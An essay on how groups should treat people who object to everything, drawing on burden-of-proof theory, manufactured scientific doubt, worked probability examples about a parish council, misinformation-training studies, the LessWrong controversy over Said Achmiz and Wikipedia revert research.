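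Bronner quotes a story that Rescorla uses about the pianist Edward Steuermann. After a concert, a man told Steuermann that he had written an essay proving that nobody could play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann replied that he did play it from memory. The man thought for a moment and said, "You're lying." Rescorla, like everyone else, finds this ridiculous, but he thinks the man has a temporary advantage, because Steuermann has to justify his claim if he wants to continue the argument.

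Bronner thinks a speaker can defend an assertion by showing something, as Steuermann could by sitting down to play. Both sides in the debate usually assume that the speaker can only make another assertion, which Bea can then challenge. If I say my watch is broken and you ask why you should believe me, I can show you the smashed watch, and you can't ask whether a watch is true. In the same way, the engineer could take the doubtful councillor to the river and let her push a screwdriver into the timber.

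As Bronner admits, this works only for claims people can check with their senses. It also doesn't stop someone who asks about relevance. The councillor can look at the sound timber and say, "Why does that matter?" Showing her more timber won't help. So an objector who wants to keep going will do better to question whether the evidence matters than whether it is true.

Rescorla's view is less demanding than it seems for a group that has to decide something. Anyone who wants to keep reasoning with the objector owes him an answer, but he has no veto. The council can vote at nine o'clock with his question still open, as long as nobody pretends to have answered it. Under Williams's view, the engineer can reply, "What makes you doubt it?", which seems sensible under either theory because a critic with a reason will be glad to give it.

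### Rules for a critical discussion

The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst turned a view like Rescorla's into a set of rules. They describe an ideal "critical discussion", in which two parties try to settle a difference of opinion on its merits. Neither may stop the other from putting forward or questioning a position, whatever the subject. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002) quotes their burden-of-proof rule, under which anyone who puts forward a position has to defend it if asked, and the critic needs no reason for asking.

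These rules also restrict habitual objectors. In the version van Eemeren and Grootendorst published in 2004, a speaker doesn't have to accept a challenge from someone who won't agree to any shared premises or rules of discussion. Once the two have agreed on a starting point, the critic can't later deny it. He has to attack the position the speaker actually took, and he can't make the same move twice. If the defence succeeds, he has to withdraw his doubt, and he can't make the speaker defend the same position again from the same premises.

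These limits deal with Bea quite well. Before they begin, Abe can ask whether she accepts weather forecasts as evidence. If she does, she has to stop questioning him when he reaches the forecast. If she won't accept anything as evidence, he has no duty to argue with her. The agreed premises serve the same purpose as Williams's default entitlements, but the critic has accepted them too, so a group can't use them to shut out a newcomer who never agreed. Real meetings, however, rarely settle their premises in advance and have no referee, so a critic who refuses to admit that the defence has succeeded can carry on just as before.

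The rules also apply to critics who take a position of their own. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) argues that everyone in a reasoned discussion should generally give reasons for their claims. It treats cases where only one side has to prove anything as exceptions, found mainly in law and formal debate, which it does not regard as directed at truth. If that is right, Williams's comparison with the presumption of innocence is a poor guide to most discussions, and a councillor who says the repair will fail can't leave all the proving to the engineer.

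Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, argue that talk of the burden of proof is often misplaced or just a rhetorical gambit. The gambit sometimes worked in the experiments reported in *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof*, where people read dialogues between two speakers and chose which of them had more to prove. They put more of the burden on whoever made the first claim, and sometimes put less on a speaker who ended with a challenge such as "What's your evidence?" A challenge can therefore reduce a speaker's burden without adding any evidence, which gives people another reason to object, besides appearing intelligent, as Amabile found harsh reviewers do.

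A clear rule for assigning the burden of proof would help, but nobody seems to have found one. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) looked at rules based on a claim's form, how strongly people believe it and the consequences of getting it wrong, and concluded that all of them fail under close examination.

### Dissent that damages science

Scientists can't end an argument by voting, the way a parish council can. People with money at stake can keep a challenge going for decades, as the tobacco companies did with the link between smoking and lung cancer. In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner asked when this kind of dissent damages knowledge.

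Biddle and Leuschner's answer depends on whom a mistake would harm. If scientists wrongly conclude that a chemical is dangerous, its makers lose money, which is a producer risk. If they wrongly conclude that it is safe, people exposed to it get ill, which is a public risk. Biddle and Leuschner argue that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful when four conditions hold together: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science; the dissenting research breaks the established standards of its field; the research avoids producer risks by increasing public ones; and the two risks fall largely on different people.

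The philosopher Torsten Wilholt gives an example of research that breaks a standard in this way. Some industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that mimics oestrogen, used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. They were therefore unlikely to find any harm, and if the chemical was dangerous, the mistake would hurt the public.

Biddle and Leuschner sensibly set aside whether the dissenters are sincere, since motives are hard to establish. They think the dissent can harm research as well as mislead the public. Climate scientists have had to spend time answering a stream of unhelpful objections, and some may have left research undone or stated their conclusions more timidly because they expected attacks.

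Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann agree that some dissent is harmful, but they doubt that anyone can reliably identify it. They make this argument in several papers and in their book *The Fight against Doubt* (2018). Scientists often disagree reasonably about what their field's standards require, and some of the most useful dissenters think the standards themselves are wrong. People with different values also disagree about which consequences are severe and which risks are worth taking. Scientists may therefore disagree about whether a particular critic is harmful or useful. If institutions use these standards and judgments about risk to decide whom to ignore or discredit, de Melo-Martín and Intemann fear that they will silence useful dissenters along with harmful ones. They would rather give the public better reasons to trust scientists, so that bad dissent does less damage.

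The bisphenol studies suggest that the criteria aren't hopeless, because scientists can check whether a study used an insensitive rat, whatever their politics. But this case is unusually clear, and identifying a study's flaw doesn't settle what to do about the people who ran it. In a 2018 reply, Leuschner accepted that the worry about wrongly disqualifying dissenters is reasonable, but argued that someone still has to expose manufactured dissent. Exposure is milder than silencing, because everyone can still read the study after learning who paid for it. But it does nothing about a sincere, unpaid critic who takes up just as much of other people's time.

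## How much does an objection tell the group if its author always objects?

Suppose a parish council hears 100 statements of fact in a year of meetings about its footbridge, and 10 of them are false, but nobody knows which. One councillor, a selective critic, objects to 8 of the false statements and 9 of the 90 true ones. Any given statement has a 10 per cent chance of being false, but one she has objected to has an 8 in 17, or 47 per cent, chance.

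Another councillor objects to all 100 statements. He catches all 10 false ones, but his other 90 objections are wrong. A statement he has objected to therefore has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the same as before he objected.

The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing how often a signal, such as an objection, occurs when a statement is false by how often it occurs when the statement is true. The selective critic objects to 80 per cent of false statements and 10 per cent of true ones, so her ratio is 8. The odds that a statement is false start at 1 to 9, and her objection raises them to 8 to 9, a probability of 47 per cent, as before. The man who objects to everything has a ratio of 1, so his objection leaves the odds at 1 to 9.

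The council also learns something when the selective critic stays silent, because the chance that the statement is false then drops to 2 in 83, or 2.4 per cent. The other councillor objects to every statement, so he never gives the council this information.

A person who objects often can still help the group, as long as the truth of a statement affects whether he objects. Suppose a council hears 100 statements, 10 of them false, and a nervous treasurer objects to all 10 and to 50 of the true ones. His objection raises the chance that a statement is false only from 10 to 17 per cent, but the council can rely completely on the 40 statements he accepts. A councillor who tosses a coin to decide whether to object does so less often than the treasurer, but the council learns nothing from his objections or his silences.

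Habitual objections can also make other people's objections less informative. If the selective critic and the habitual objector both put unsigned slips in a box, the council gets 117 slips, 18 of which concern false statements. A slip drawn at random then has a 15 per cent chance of pointing to an error. A clerk could identify the selective critic's objections by picking out the 17 statements with two slips, but this method fails once the habitual objector misses a few meetings.

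### What checking costs

Answering an objection usually takes longer than making one. Suppose the council takes five minutes to answer each objection, and the answer always settles whether the statement was false. The council would spend 85 minutes answering the selective critic and find 8 errors, or about 11 minutes per error. It would spend 500 minutes answering the man who objects to everything and find all 10, or 50 minutes per error.

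That is an average of 50 minutes per error. With the selective critic, the council could have found 8 of those errors in 85 minutes. The other 415 minutes are spent finding the 2 errors that the selective critic missed, so each of these takes about 207 minutes.

A check is worth making when the chance that the statement is false, multiplied by the time a missed error would waste, is greater than the time the check takes. If the selective critic has let a statement pass, the chance that it is false is 2 in 83, so a five-minute check is worth making only if a missed error would waste more than 207 minutes. If she has objected to the statement, the threshold is 11 minutes. If the council has no selective critic, the threshold is 50 minutes for every statement, so someone who objects to everything is more useful there than in a council that has one.

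Critics can also fall between these two. If the selective critic were more suspicious but no better at telling true from false, they might object to 9 of the false statements and 18 of the true ones.

| Critic | False statements challenged (of 10) | True statements challenged (of 90) | Chance that a challenged statement is false | Time spent answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 8 | 9 | 47% | 85 minutes |
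| More suspicious | 9 | 18 | 33% | 135 minutes |
| Objects to everything | 10 | 90 | 10% | 500 minutes |

Catching the ninth error takes an extra 50 minutes, and catching the tenth takes an extra 365. If a missed error wastes two hours of the council's time, the council should want its selective critic to be more suspicious, but not to object to everything.

Some errors do far more harm than others. If the engineer gets the date of the last repainting wrong, it probably won't matter. If he is wrong about the piers, the council may spend £10,000 on a repair that soon fails. Nine councillors who spend 207 minutes in a meeting use about 31 hours between them, worth roughly £620 at £20 an hour. So the council should check what the engineer says about the piers, even if its selective critic doesn't object to it, and skip the repainting date. If the decision depends on only 5 of the 100 statements,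 checking all five takes 25 minutes.

It makes sense to check everything when a missed error can kill someone and the checks are quick. Surgical teams count their swabs before closing a patient, and pilots run through checklists for aircraft they have flown hundreds of times. If the council could check a statement in ten seconds, its threshold would fall from 207 minutes to about 7. Unlike the question "How can anyone know that?", a swab count also has a definite answer, and nurses don't take it as a slight because they know it happens every time.

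### Judging the argument instead of the critic

So far the council has learned only that somebody objected. But most objections come with a reason, which people can judge for themselves. Zack Davis makes this argument in *Critic contributions are logically irrelevant*, a LessWrong essay. He was defending people who criticise others' posts without writing their own, but his reasoning also covers habitual objectors. He argues that a critical comment is valuable because it may alert readers to an error, and that it does this equally well whoever wrote it.

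Davis gives an example from his own writing. He had implied that the continuous functions on the real numbers form a "normed space" if the size of a function is the upper limit of its absolute value. A size must be finite, but a function such as f(x) = x grows without limit. A commenter pointed out the mistake. Davis says it makes no difference whether the commenter had a mathematics degree, was a language model, or was a program printing random characters that happened to form the right sentence. The text "screens off" its author, meaning that once readers have the text, knowing where it came from adds nothing.

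However, he says the author is irrelevant only if readers know for certain how valuable the comment is. When they are unsure, their guess should depend partly on who wrote it, which is why nobody would let the random-character program comment on their blog. He also accepts that athletes who can't tell good advice from bad should prefer a coach who has played the game, but he doubts that writing posts prepares people to write comments the way playing prepares them to coach.

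Davis would be right about the man who objects to everything if the council could see at a glance which arguments were sound, and if the man found the real flaw in each false statement. He would then be the council's best critic, because it would learn of all 10 errors from him, including the 2 that the selective critic missed, and his 90 bad arguments would do no harm.

But evaluating arguments takes time. Suppose the council spends half a minute skimming each of his 100 arguments and five minutes on any that still look plausible. If 9 of the 10 good arguments and 9 of the 90 bad ones survive the skim, the council spends 140 minutes and finds 9 errors. It finds one more error than it does with the selective critic and spends only 55 more minutes, so he may well be worth hearing. A habitual objector takes up more of the group's time if he argues well. If half his bad arguments survive the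 skim, the council spends 320 minutes, which is 235 more than it spends on the selective critic, and still finds only one more error.

Davis had quoted Oliver Habryka's complaint about one critic. Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, made a similar point in the comments. He wrote that outside technical fields where readers can easily check claims, a critique is almost always a request for a long exchange, whose value depends heavily on the critic. He thinks criticism is easy to produce, often wrong and hard to evaluate, so he wants evidence that critics have done good work of their own. Another commenter replied that most critics would be content with "oops, good pickup", and that exchanges drag on because authors don't agree.

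A third commenter noticed that even the correction to Davis's mathematics was more useful coming from a known mathematician. Readers who couldn't follow it could take the mathematician's word for it, but if a stranger had made it, they would have had to work through the argument or wait for someone else to do so.

Davis concludes that people who disapprove of critics for not writing posts must care about something other than correctness, such as keeping authors motivated. This doesn't follow if readers are short of time. A council that cares only about correctness and has 85 minutes will find 8 errors by answering the selective critic, but only 1.7 on average by answering 17 random objections from the man who always objects. It therefore needs to know who is objecting to use its time well.

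Davis makes a stronger case about what the group needs to know. A person's likelihood ratio comes from his record of objections, not from the posts he has written or the bridges he has built. One commenter asked why Habryka couldn't judge critics by their other critiques, which is a better test than the one Habryka proposed. Someone who has never written a post may have a ratio of 8 when a prolific author's is 1. The record hardly matters when anyone can check an objection in a few seconds, as with f(x) = x. If the group ignores such an objection because the same man objects to everything, it misses a correction it could easily have checked.

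### When only the objectors speak

A group can also misjudge how many of its members object. The organiser of a young nonprofit's annual appeal sent it to several mailing lists, whose readers were mostly programmers, atheists, libertarians and science-fiction fans. Almost immediately, people began posting their reasons for not giving. Some questioned the nonprofit's mission, and others suggested other sources of money but didn't offer to approach them.

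Meanwhile donations were coming in, some with warm notes. One donor sent $111.11 and explained that he had decided to give one more hundred, one more ten, and so on down to the penny. But none of the donors posted to the lists. When they read the lists the next day, they found arguments against donating and no sign that anyone else had donated. The organiser contrasted this with the synagogue he had once had to attend, where members called out their pledges from their seats.

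This is one man's recollection, without figures, but simple assumptions are enough to produce the effect. Suppose 200 people read an announcement and 30 per cent of them disagree with it. If half of those 60 people post, and 5 per cent of the other 140 do, there are 30 hostile posts and 7 friendly ones. So 81 per cent of the posts are hostile, although 70 per cent of the readers have no objection.

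Everyone who objected in this example had a reason. A forum member who comments only when she has something to add is being considerate, but if everyone does the same, anyone who treats the comments as an opinion poll will mistake the minority for the majority. A reader who knew that half of one side and a twentieth of the other had posted could work out that the sides numbered 60 and 140, but usually nobody knows those rates.

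The organiser blamed a culture in which people show their intelligence by disagreeing. He imagined an audience fleeing a conference because the first two people at the microphone only praised the talk. He wanted people to voice their agreement as well as their objections. One reader said that agreeing with him in public felt sycophantic, and that he also preferred to post only when he had something to contribute. The reader suggested a feature that would list the members who broadly agreed. This would give a more accurate count of support without filling the discussion with comments that only expressed agreement.

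The missing agreement probably matters, since a single truthful ally made Asch's subjects much less likely to go along with the majority. The donors had plenty of allies they couldn't see, so unlike in Asch's experiment, the majority they faced only looked unanimous. Nobody measured whether the donors gave less the following year.

### Suspicion is not discernment

The closest evidence on whether a habit of objecting trains people to notice falsehoods comes from experiments in which psychologists tried to teach people to spot false news. These experiments test whether encouraging suspicion makes people better judges, but they can't show what happens in a meeting, because the participants rated headlines and claims on their own.

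The researchers use signal detection theory. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the theory grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator can catch more enemy planes by getting better at telling planes from static, or just by calling more blips planes. The theory measures the first as discrimination and the second as response bias. On its standard model, the selective critic and her more suspicious version have the same discrimination. The suspicious one catches an extra error only because she objects more readily, which also leads her to make 9 more mistaken objections.

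Much of the research concerns *Bad News*, a browser game in which players spend about 15 minutes building an audience by spreading fake news. They learn six manipulative techniques, such as impersonating people and proposing conspiracy theories, which the designers hope they will then recognise elsewhere. Early studies reported that players trusted false headlines less after playing.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five papers on the games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. In one experiment, 96 people rated 18 false tweets and 3 true ones before and after playing *Bad News*. The original analysis left out the true tweets. When they were included, the players' ability to tell true tweets from false ones went from 0.73 to 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the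 change could easily have been due to chance. Their bias towards calling tweets false rose from 0.07 to 0.24, on a scale from −1 to 1. People who played Tetris instead showed no significant change in either measure.

Some of the reanalysed studies did show better discrimination. In the largest, with 13,564 players, it rose from 0.88 to 0.91. But its true headlines included one that even very suspicious people would hardly doubt, that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border. In a study of *Go Viral!*, discrimination rose from 0.86 to 0.89, but it also rose by 0.02 among people who had played Tetris.

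*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) found much the same in four new versions of the tweet experiment, with 353 Canadian students and more true tweets. Playing *Bad News* reduced belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true ones by 0.51, and didn't improve students' ability to tell true tweets from false ones.

Milder encouragement can have a similar effect. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two mock Facebook posts. Depending on the group, the posts contained fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. There was also a control group. Everyone then rated the accuracy of two false and three true statements on a four-point scale.

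In the United States, fact-checks that emphasised who had made a false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. News coverage that warned about misinformation without saying how rare it is lowered belief in both by about the same amount, 0.14 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. Only the American fact-checks made people better at telling true statements from false ones. In Poland, the coverage that didn't say how rare misinformation is made people worse at telling them apart, and in Hong Kong nothing had a significant effect. The American effects had disappeared a week later, so a single warning probably doesn't make anyone a habitual doubter.

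Hoes and colleagues note that most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, so a small loss of trust in everything can outweigh a larger gain in rejecting falsehoods. The council is in the same position, with 90 true statements and 10 false ones. People may also be too suspicious already. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) combined results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants, and found that people tell true news from false quite well but are better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

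The effect of the training is still disputed. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos of this kind improve discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. This is the best evidence against the earlier findings. Stafford became somewhat more inclined to think the training works, but he noted that the experiments all came from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, combining their results won't correct it.

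Another analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that this kind of training and media literacy lessons made people more inclined to call things false, but no better at telling what was false from what was true.

Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, looked again at an Indian study in which *Bad News* had clearly improved people's ability to tell true headlines from fake ones. Everyone in that study had seen the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set after it, so the second set may have been easier. When they swapped the sets for half of their 150 Indian participants, they found no improvement and no significant overall increase in suspicion.

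*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, raises the possibility that some of the suspicion may come from the experiments themselves. Someone who has just read 18 false tweets and 3 true ones has good reason to expect the next one to be false. That wouldn't explain why Tetris players, who saw the same tweets, became less suspicious than *Bad News* players, but *Bad News* may have made its players notice the imbalance.

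Researchers have found better ways to improve people's judgement than telling them to watch out. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* reports that paying people for correct answers helped them tell real news from false without making them more suspicious. In *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation*, Leder and colleagues (2024) added exercises to the games that told players whether their answers were right. Players got better at telling real news from false, mostly because they recognised more of the real news, although Seabrooke and colleagues consider the gain negligible. Habitual objectors seldom get this kind of feedback, because after answering an objection, a council usually moves on without recording who was right.

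## What does constant challenge cost in time, ideas and contributors?

The parish council pays its engineer to answer questions about the footbridge, so he will probably keep answering them however tiresome the meetings get. People who write for online forums or edit encyclopedias are unpaid and can stop whenever they like. If constant objections make them stop, the group also loses everything they would have written later.

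Typing "Can you give an example?" takes seconds, but finding a good example may take an hour. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), Oliver Habryka guessed that answering a critical comment well enough to satisfy most readers takes about five times as long as writing it. At that ratio, a critic who spends an hour writing 30 two-minute objections creates five hours of work for other people. That is a small burden when spread across 30 authors, at ten minutes each, but a large one when it all falls on one author.

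She could ignore them, but readers may then decide that she has no answer. Zack Davis (2026), in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, defends readers who do this, because authors who can't answer a question are more likely to stay silent. He is right that silence is evidence, but it becomes weaker evidence as the number of questions grows. Suppose authors with no answer stay silent 90 per cent of the time, and authors with a good answer stay silent 30 per cent of the time because they are busy or didn't see the question. Silence is then three times as likely from an author with no answer. If authors get so many questions that they skip 80 per cent of those they could answer, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and readers can learn almost nothing from silence. But a reader who sees one unanswered question may not know about the other 29, and will think worse of the author than he should.

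Authors who find constant challenge unrewarding may leave, which can make things worse for those who stay. Suppose a forum has 100 authors who each write one post a month, and ten critics who together write 200 objections a month, or two per post. If 20 authors leave because of this and the critics keep writing 200 objections, each post gets 2.5. If another 15 authors then leave, each post gets about three, and if 15 more follow, the remaining 50 authors get four each. By then the critics have gone from 9 per cent of the active members to 17 per cent.

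This spiral depends on the critics having a fixed amount of time to fill. If each critic instead objects to one post in five, every post gets two objections however many authors are left, and the forum loses only 20 authors.

### The dispute at LessWrong

Members of LessWrong have argued about these losses for about eight years, mostly because of one commenter, Said Achmiz, who has used the site since 2010. In 2023, two moderators, Ben Pace and Raymond Arnold, credited him with doing more to keep the site running than anyone outside the organisations behind it, partly by building and maintaining other websites for reading its essays. Arnold also called him one of the two most complained-about users.

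In one of the main warnings that Habryka reprints, from about 2018, Pace told Achmiz that the site needed people to produce ideas as well as people to evaluate them. Pace said that Achmiz's comments often contained very good ideas, but that he and most of the writers he had talked to found the comments aggressive. He feared the comments would drive writers away before the moderators had built a better way to judge the writing. As Arnold remembers it, Achmiz replied that the moderators' preferred norms made no sense to him or did harm, and that a forum that cares about truth needs comments like his.

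In 2020, Achmiz wrote that authors are always obliged to answer simple requests for a definition or an example, and that readers should assume an author who doesn't is ignorant. Habryka quotes this as evidence that nobody can safely ignore Achmiz. Davis points out that Achmiz clarified the same day that the answer could come from somebody else, or in the author's later work. In 2023, Achmiz also told people to downvote and ignore any comment they thought was bad, including his own.

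That was the year of his long public conflict with Duncan Sabien, who had written many well-received posts for the site. Sabien's essay "Killing Socrates" asks readers to see Socrates as a worried Athenian might have. This Athenian thinks the city will survive only if builders get more credit than critics, and that Socrates has found a way around this. Socrates attacks but never defends, asks everyone else to define their terms, and cheerfully pleads ignorance when they object. Sabien thinks a city needs one or two people like this to say obvious truths that others won't. But he thinks that if the young copy Socrates, the most sensitive builders will leave first. Critics will then make up more of those who remain, and building will become less rewarding for the next most sensitive.

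Sabien based the essay on a comment by Vaniver, another longtime member of LessWrong. Vaniver had asked authors why they wrote so little for the site, and heard that harsh comments were a big drawback. One reader replied that they had left a summer programme they had co-founded in the same community because of criticism from people on the sidelines. Their next programme, with people who had never heard of that community, went much better. Another reader also found such critics annoying, but doubted that the site would improve without them, since losing them would not bring back the same people in a more constructive form.

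Arnold thought the essay was a thinly veiled attempt to turn people against Achmiz, who couldn't reply beneath it. He also thought something had to change, so he limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. He wrote that most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable and good, and that the first couple on a post were usually worthwhile. He thought the harm came from the long exchanges that followed.

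In August 2025, Habryka banned Achmiz for three years and described how he thought Achmiz's exchanges with authors usually went. Achmiz asks an innocent-seeming question that makes the author look negligent if she doesn't answer. She writes a long reply, and he dismisses it as confused or insufficient. She tries again, with the same result. Someone asks what standard he is applying, and he says he isn't judging anybody. Eventually she gives up, feeling that many people on the site hate her, and probably doesn't post again. In a mathematics seminar, Habryka says, someone who kept asking easily answered questions would lose standing and be asked to interrupt less. On a forum, people come and go, nobody can hear the tone of a question, and a thread can continue indefinitely.

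Habryka saw some value in the criticism. He says that when he asks people about LessWrong's culture, more than half either praise it for forcing them to get their arguments together or complain that commenters tear apart points their arguments don't depend on. He thinks both groups are right, and that Achmiz's comments are often the reason for both impressions. He also credits Achmiz with protecting the site from the empty mutual praise he associates with LinkedIn, though he was more worried about the site filling up with sneering.

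Achmiz replied that this account assumed what it had to prove, because Habryka had written of trying to get him to "understand and learn" how to comment well when the two of them disagreed about how a forum should work. He also challenged the comparison with the seminar, inviting readers to look up every comment in which he had asked for examples and count how often the author had easily supplied some. If authors mostly couldn't, he was not asking the kind of question that Habryka's seminar would punish. Nobody in the exchange reported doing the count. It would be worth doing, although a low number could mean either that the authors were bluffing or that good examples take a long time to find.

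Achmiz also listed things the moderators could have tried before banning him, such as a better way for users to ignore each other, separate sections with different standards of rigour, or explicit rules against particular kinds of comment.

In May 2026, Davis, a friend of Achmiz, published an 18,000-word rebuttal. He had already argued that a critic's own contributions are irrelevant to whether the criticism is correct. Now he noticed that in the complaint Habryka quotes, unhappy authors call the comments unimportant, unhelpful and superior in tone, but never wrong. He concludes that misrepresentation can't be a widespread problem on the site. This is a sharp observation, but two paragraphs later Habryka describes threads that go off course because of someone's "extremely confident assumption about what you intended to say", which is a complaint about being misread. A correct objection can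 also waste time. For example, proof that the repaired footbridge will last nine years and not ten wouldn't change the council's vote. Davis would still want the correction, because readers might otherwise believe the mistake. That seems right for a one-line correction, but less so for a thread of a hundred comments.

Davis also objects that Habryka treats criticism as a penalty. "Arguing is not a punishment!" he writes. He is most convincing about particular cases. Benjamin Hoffman claimed that his 2018 post about yeast would enable readers to make hard cider from apples. Achmiz cited cider-making instructions which warned that naive methods give poor results. Habryka lists this among his examples of insinuation and doesn't discuss whether Achmiz was right. But anyone can check that by making cider, so Achmiz was testing Hoffman's claim. Habryka also wrote that Achmiz did little of the intellectual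 work in that thread, although at the time he had called one of Achmiz's comments there, about 750 words long, "a great comment".

Davis thinks the five-to-one ratio is irrelevant. He says checking is often easier than creating, an honest author should be glad when a question exposes a flaw, and other users can vote down the silly questions. But while an author may be grateful for the one question in 30 that finds a real flaw, she has to spend time reading and thinking about all 30 to find it, unless she trusts other people's votes. Habryka suspects a handful of very active users cast most of the votes deep in these threads, though he hasn't looked at the voting data.

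The two sides also disagree about how many authors Achmiz drove away. Habryka said that many top authors had cited Achmiz as a main reason for not posting, and he had earlier named several and mentioned dozens of others. Davis asked one of them, Scott Alexander, who said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him, but later added that he trusted Habryka's memory of their conversation. Another, Jacob Falkovich, had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz became positive once he learned that Achmiz was being disagreeable on purpose. But Sabien had said plainly that he kept an essay off the site because of Achmiz, and Achmiz accepted that example when Habryka cited it. Several other authors said Achmiz made the site worse for them, though some of them opposed banning him or later softened.

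The evidence from LessWrong consists of testimony from people with a stake in the argument, plus one moderator's guess about how long replies take. Neither Habryka nor Davis compared the site with a similar one that had no such critic, or counted posts before and after the ban. The testimony also misses authors who left quietly and readers who never realized that a critic had saved them from a mistake. Nor does the evidence establish that Achmiz objects automatically. Davis describes him as someone who asks when he doesn't understand and won't pretend that he does. To judge how selective he was, we would need to know which posts he read without commenting on.

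### Reverted editors on Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps a record of its volunteers' edits and which ones were rejected. An editor can reject a change to an article by reverting it, which restores the earlier version and usually takes less effort than the change did. *Don't Bite the Newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011) examined 200,000 reverted edits, excluding vandalism, and 200,000 edits that were not reverted, each by a different editor. It compared the editors' activity in the week before with their activity in the next four weeks.

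In the first week after a revert, activity rose by about 0.3 standard deviations among editors whose work survived and fell by about 0.1 among those who were reverted. Being reverted roughly halved the odds that someone was still editing eight weeks later. People who had been on Wikipedia for over a year returned to their normal activity within two weeks, but those in their first month took more than four.

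The same study also found that reverted editors who kept going did better work afterwards, at least in other editors' judgment. The chance that someone would revert their later edits fell by about four percentage points, from a base of 11%. They also produced more text per day that survived later revisions, and this held on average even when Halfaker and colleagues included the people who had quit. The researchers concluded that reverting does Wikipedia more good than harm.

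Some of that improvement may come from caution, since reverted editors also began making smaller changes. Some may be luck, because people are often reverted during a bad week, perhaps while working on a disputed article, and would have done better the next week anyway. Four weeks is also a short time to measure the loss of a newcomer who might have edited for ten years.

English Wikipedia's active editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) examined whether newcomers had got worse or were being treated worse. They had volunteers read the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates, and judge whether each person was trying to help. From 2006 on, the volunteers judged that about four in five were trying to help, with little change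 over time. But between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of these good-faith newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1 to 18.2 per cent. The share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 per cent and didn't recover.

Reverts can't directly explain most of that fall. An extra 12 per cent of good-faith newcomers had their work reverted. If all of them left, and a quarter would otherwise have stayed, retention would have dropped by about three percentage points, but it dropped by 14. Editors were also deleting newcomers' articles, which the revert figures don't include, and the rules were becoming harder for newcomers to influence. Halfaker and colleagues say Wikipedia's reaction to its growth was to blame "at least in part", and found that newcomers became less likely to stay each year, whether or not anyone had rejected their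 work.

One of their findings concerns something close to automatic disagreement. Wikipedia's custom is that after a revert, the two editors should discuss it. When newcomers tried to, editors who had reverted them by hand replied 56 per cent of the time in 2010. Editors using Huggle, a program for judging edits as quickly as possible, replied only 7 per cent of the time. Objecting had become so quick and easy that the objectors had no time for discussion. Newcomers reverted with such tools were also less likely to stay than those reverted by hand, although the estimate for good-faith newcomers is so imprecise that the true difference could be huge or almost nothing.

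Other sites have followed a similar pattern. *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (Community Data Science Collective, 2018) describes a replication on 769 of the largest wikis hosted by the company Wikia, which on average also grew, levelled off and declined. The University of Washington (2025), describing later research by Benjamin Mako Hill, a member of the same team, reports that successful volunteer-written sites tend to grow steeply for five to seven years and then gradually get less new content, whether they cover rock climbing or software. Ageing communities everywhere may become harder on newcomers, but they may also decline for reasons that have little to do with criticism, such as running out of easy things to write.

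Kindness seems to help a little in keeping volunteers. Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026), in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, compared newcomers whose questions to a mentor got a reply with similar newcomers whose questions didn't. In the next two weeks, 22 per cent of those who got a reply edited an article, and an estimated 20 per cent of them would have done so without one. They also cite a randomised experiment on German Wikipedia, in which a symbolic award raised the share of newcomers active the following month from 35 to 42 per cent. However, Halfaker and colleagues cite a study of Wikipedia's topic groups in which constructive negative feedback led newcomers to contribute relatively more, and praise didn't.

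People may also mind opposition less when they came looking for it. On Reddit's Change My View, users post an opinion so that others can argue against it. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) reports that in 2018, users were less likely to have downvoted people who commented only once than the first comments of people who went on to post more. This is the opposite of what we would expect if disapproval drove people away. A downvote is much milder than a long argument, so the finding doesn't refute Habryka, but it does suggest that some people stay because they want to argue.

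### Does criticism choke the supply of ideas?

Volunteers who stay may still keep their more unusual ideas to themselves. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, thought criticism made people withhold such ideas, so he told groups to produce as many ideas as possible and criticise none of them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Improve Creative Brainstorming With Constructive Criticism* quotes him calling creativity "so delicate a flower that praise tends to make it bloom".

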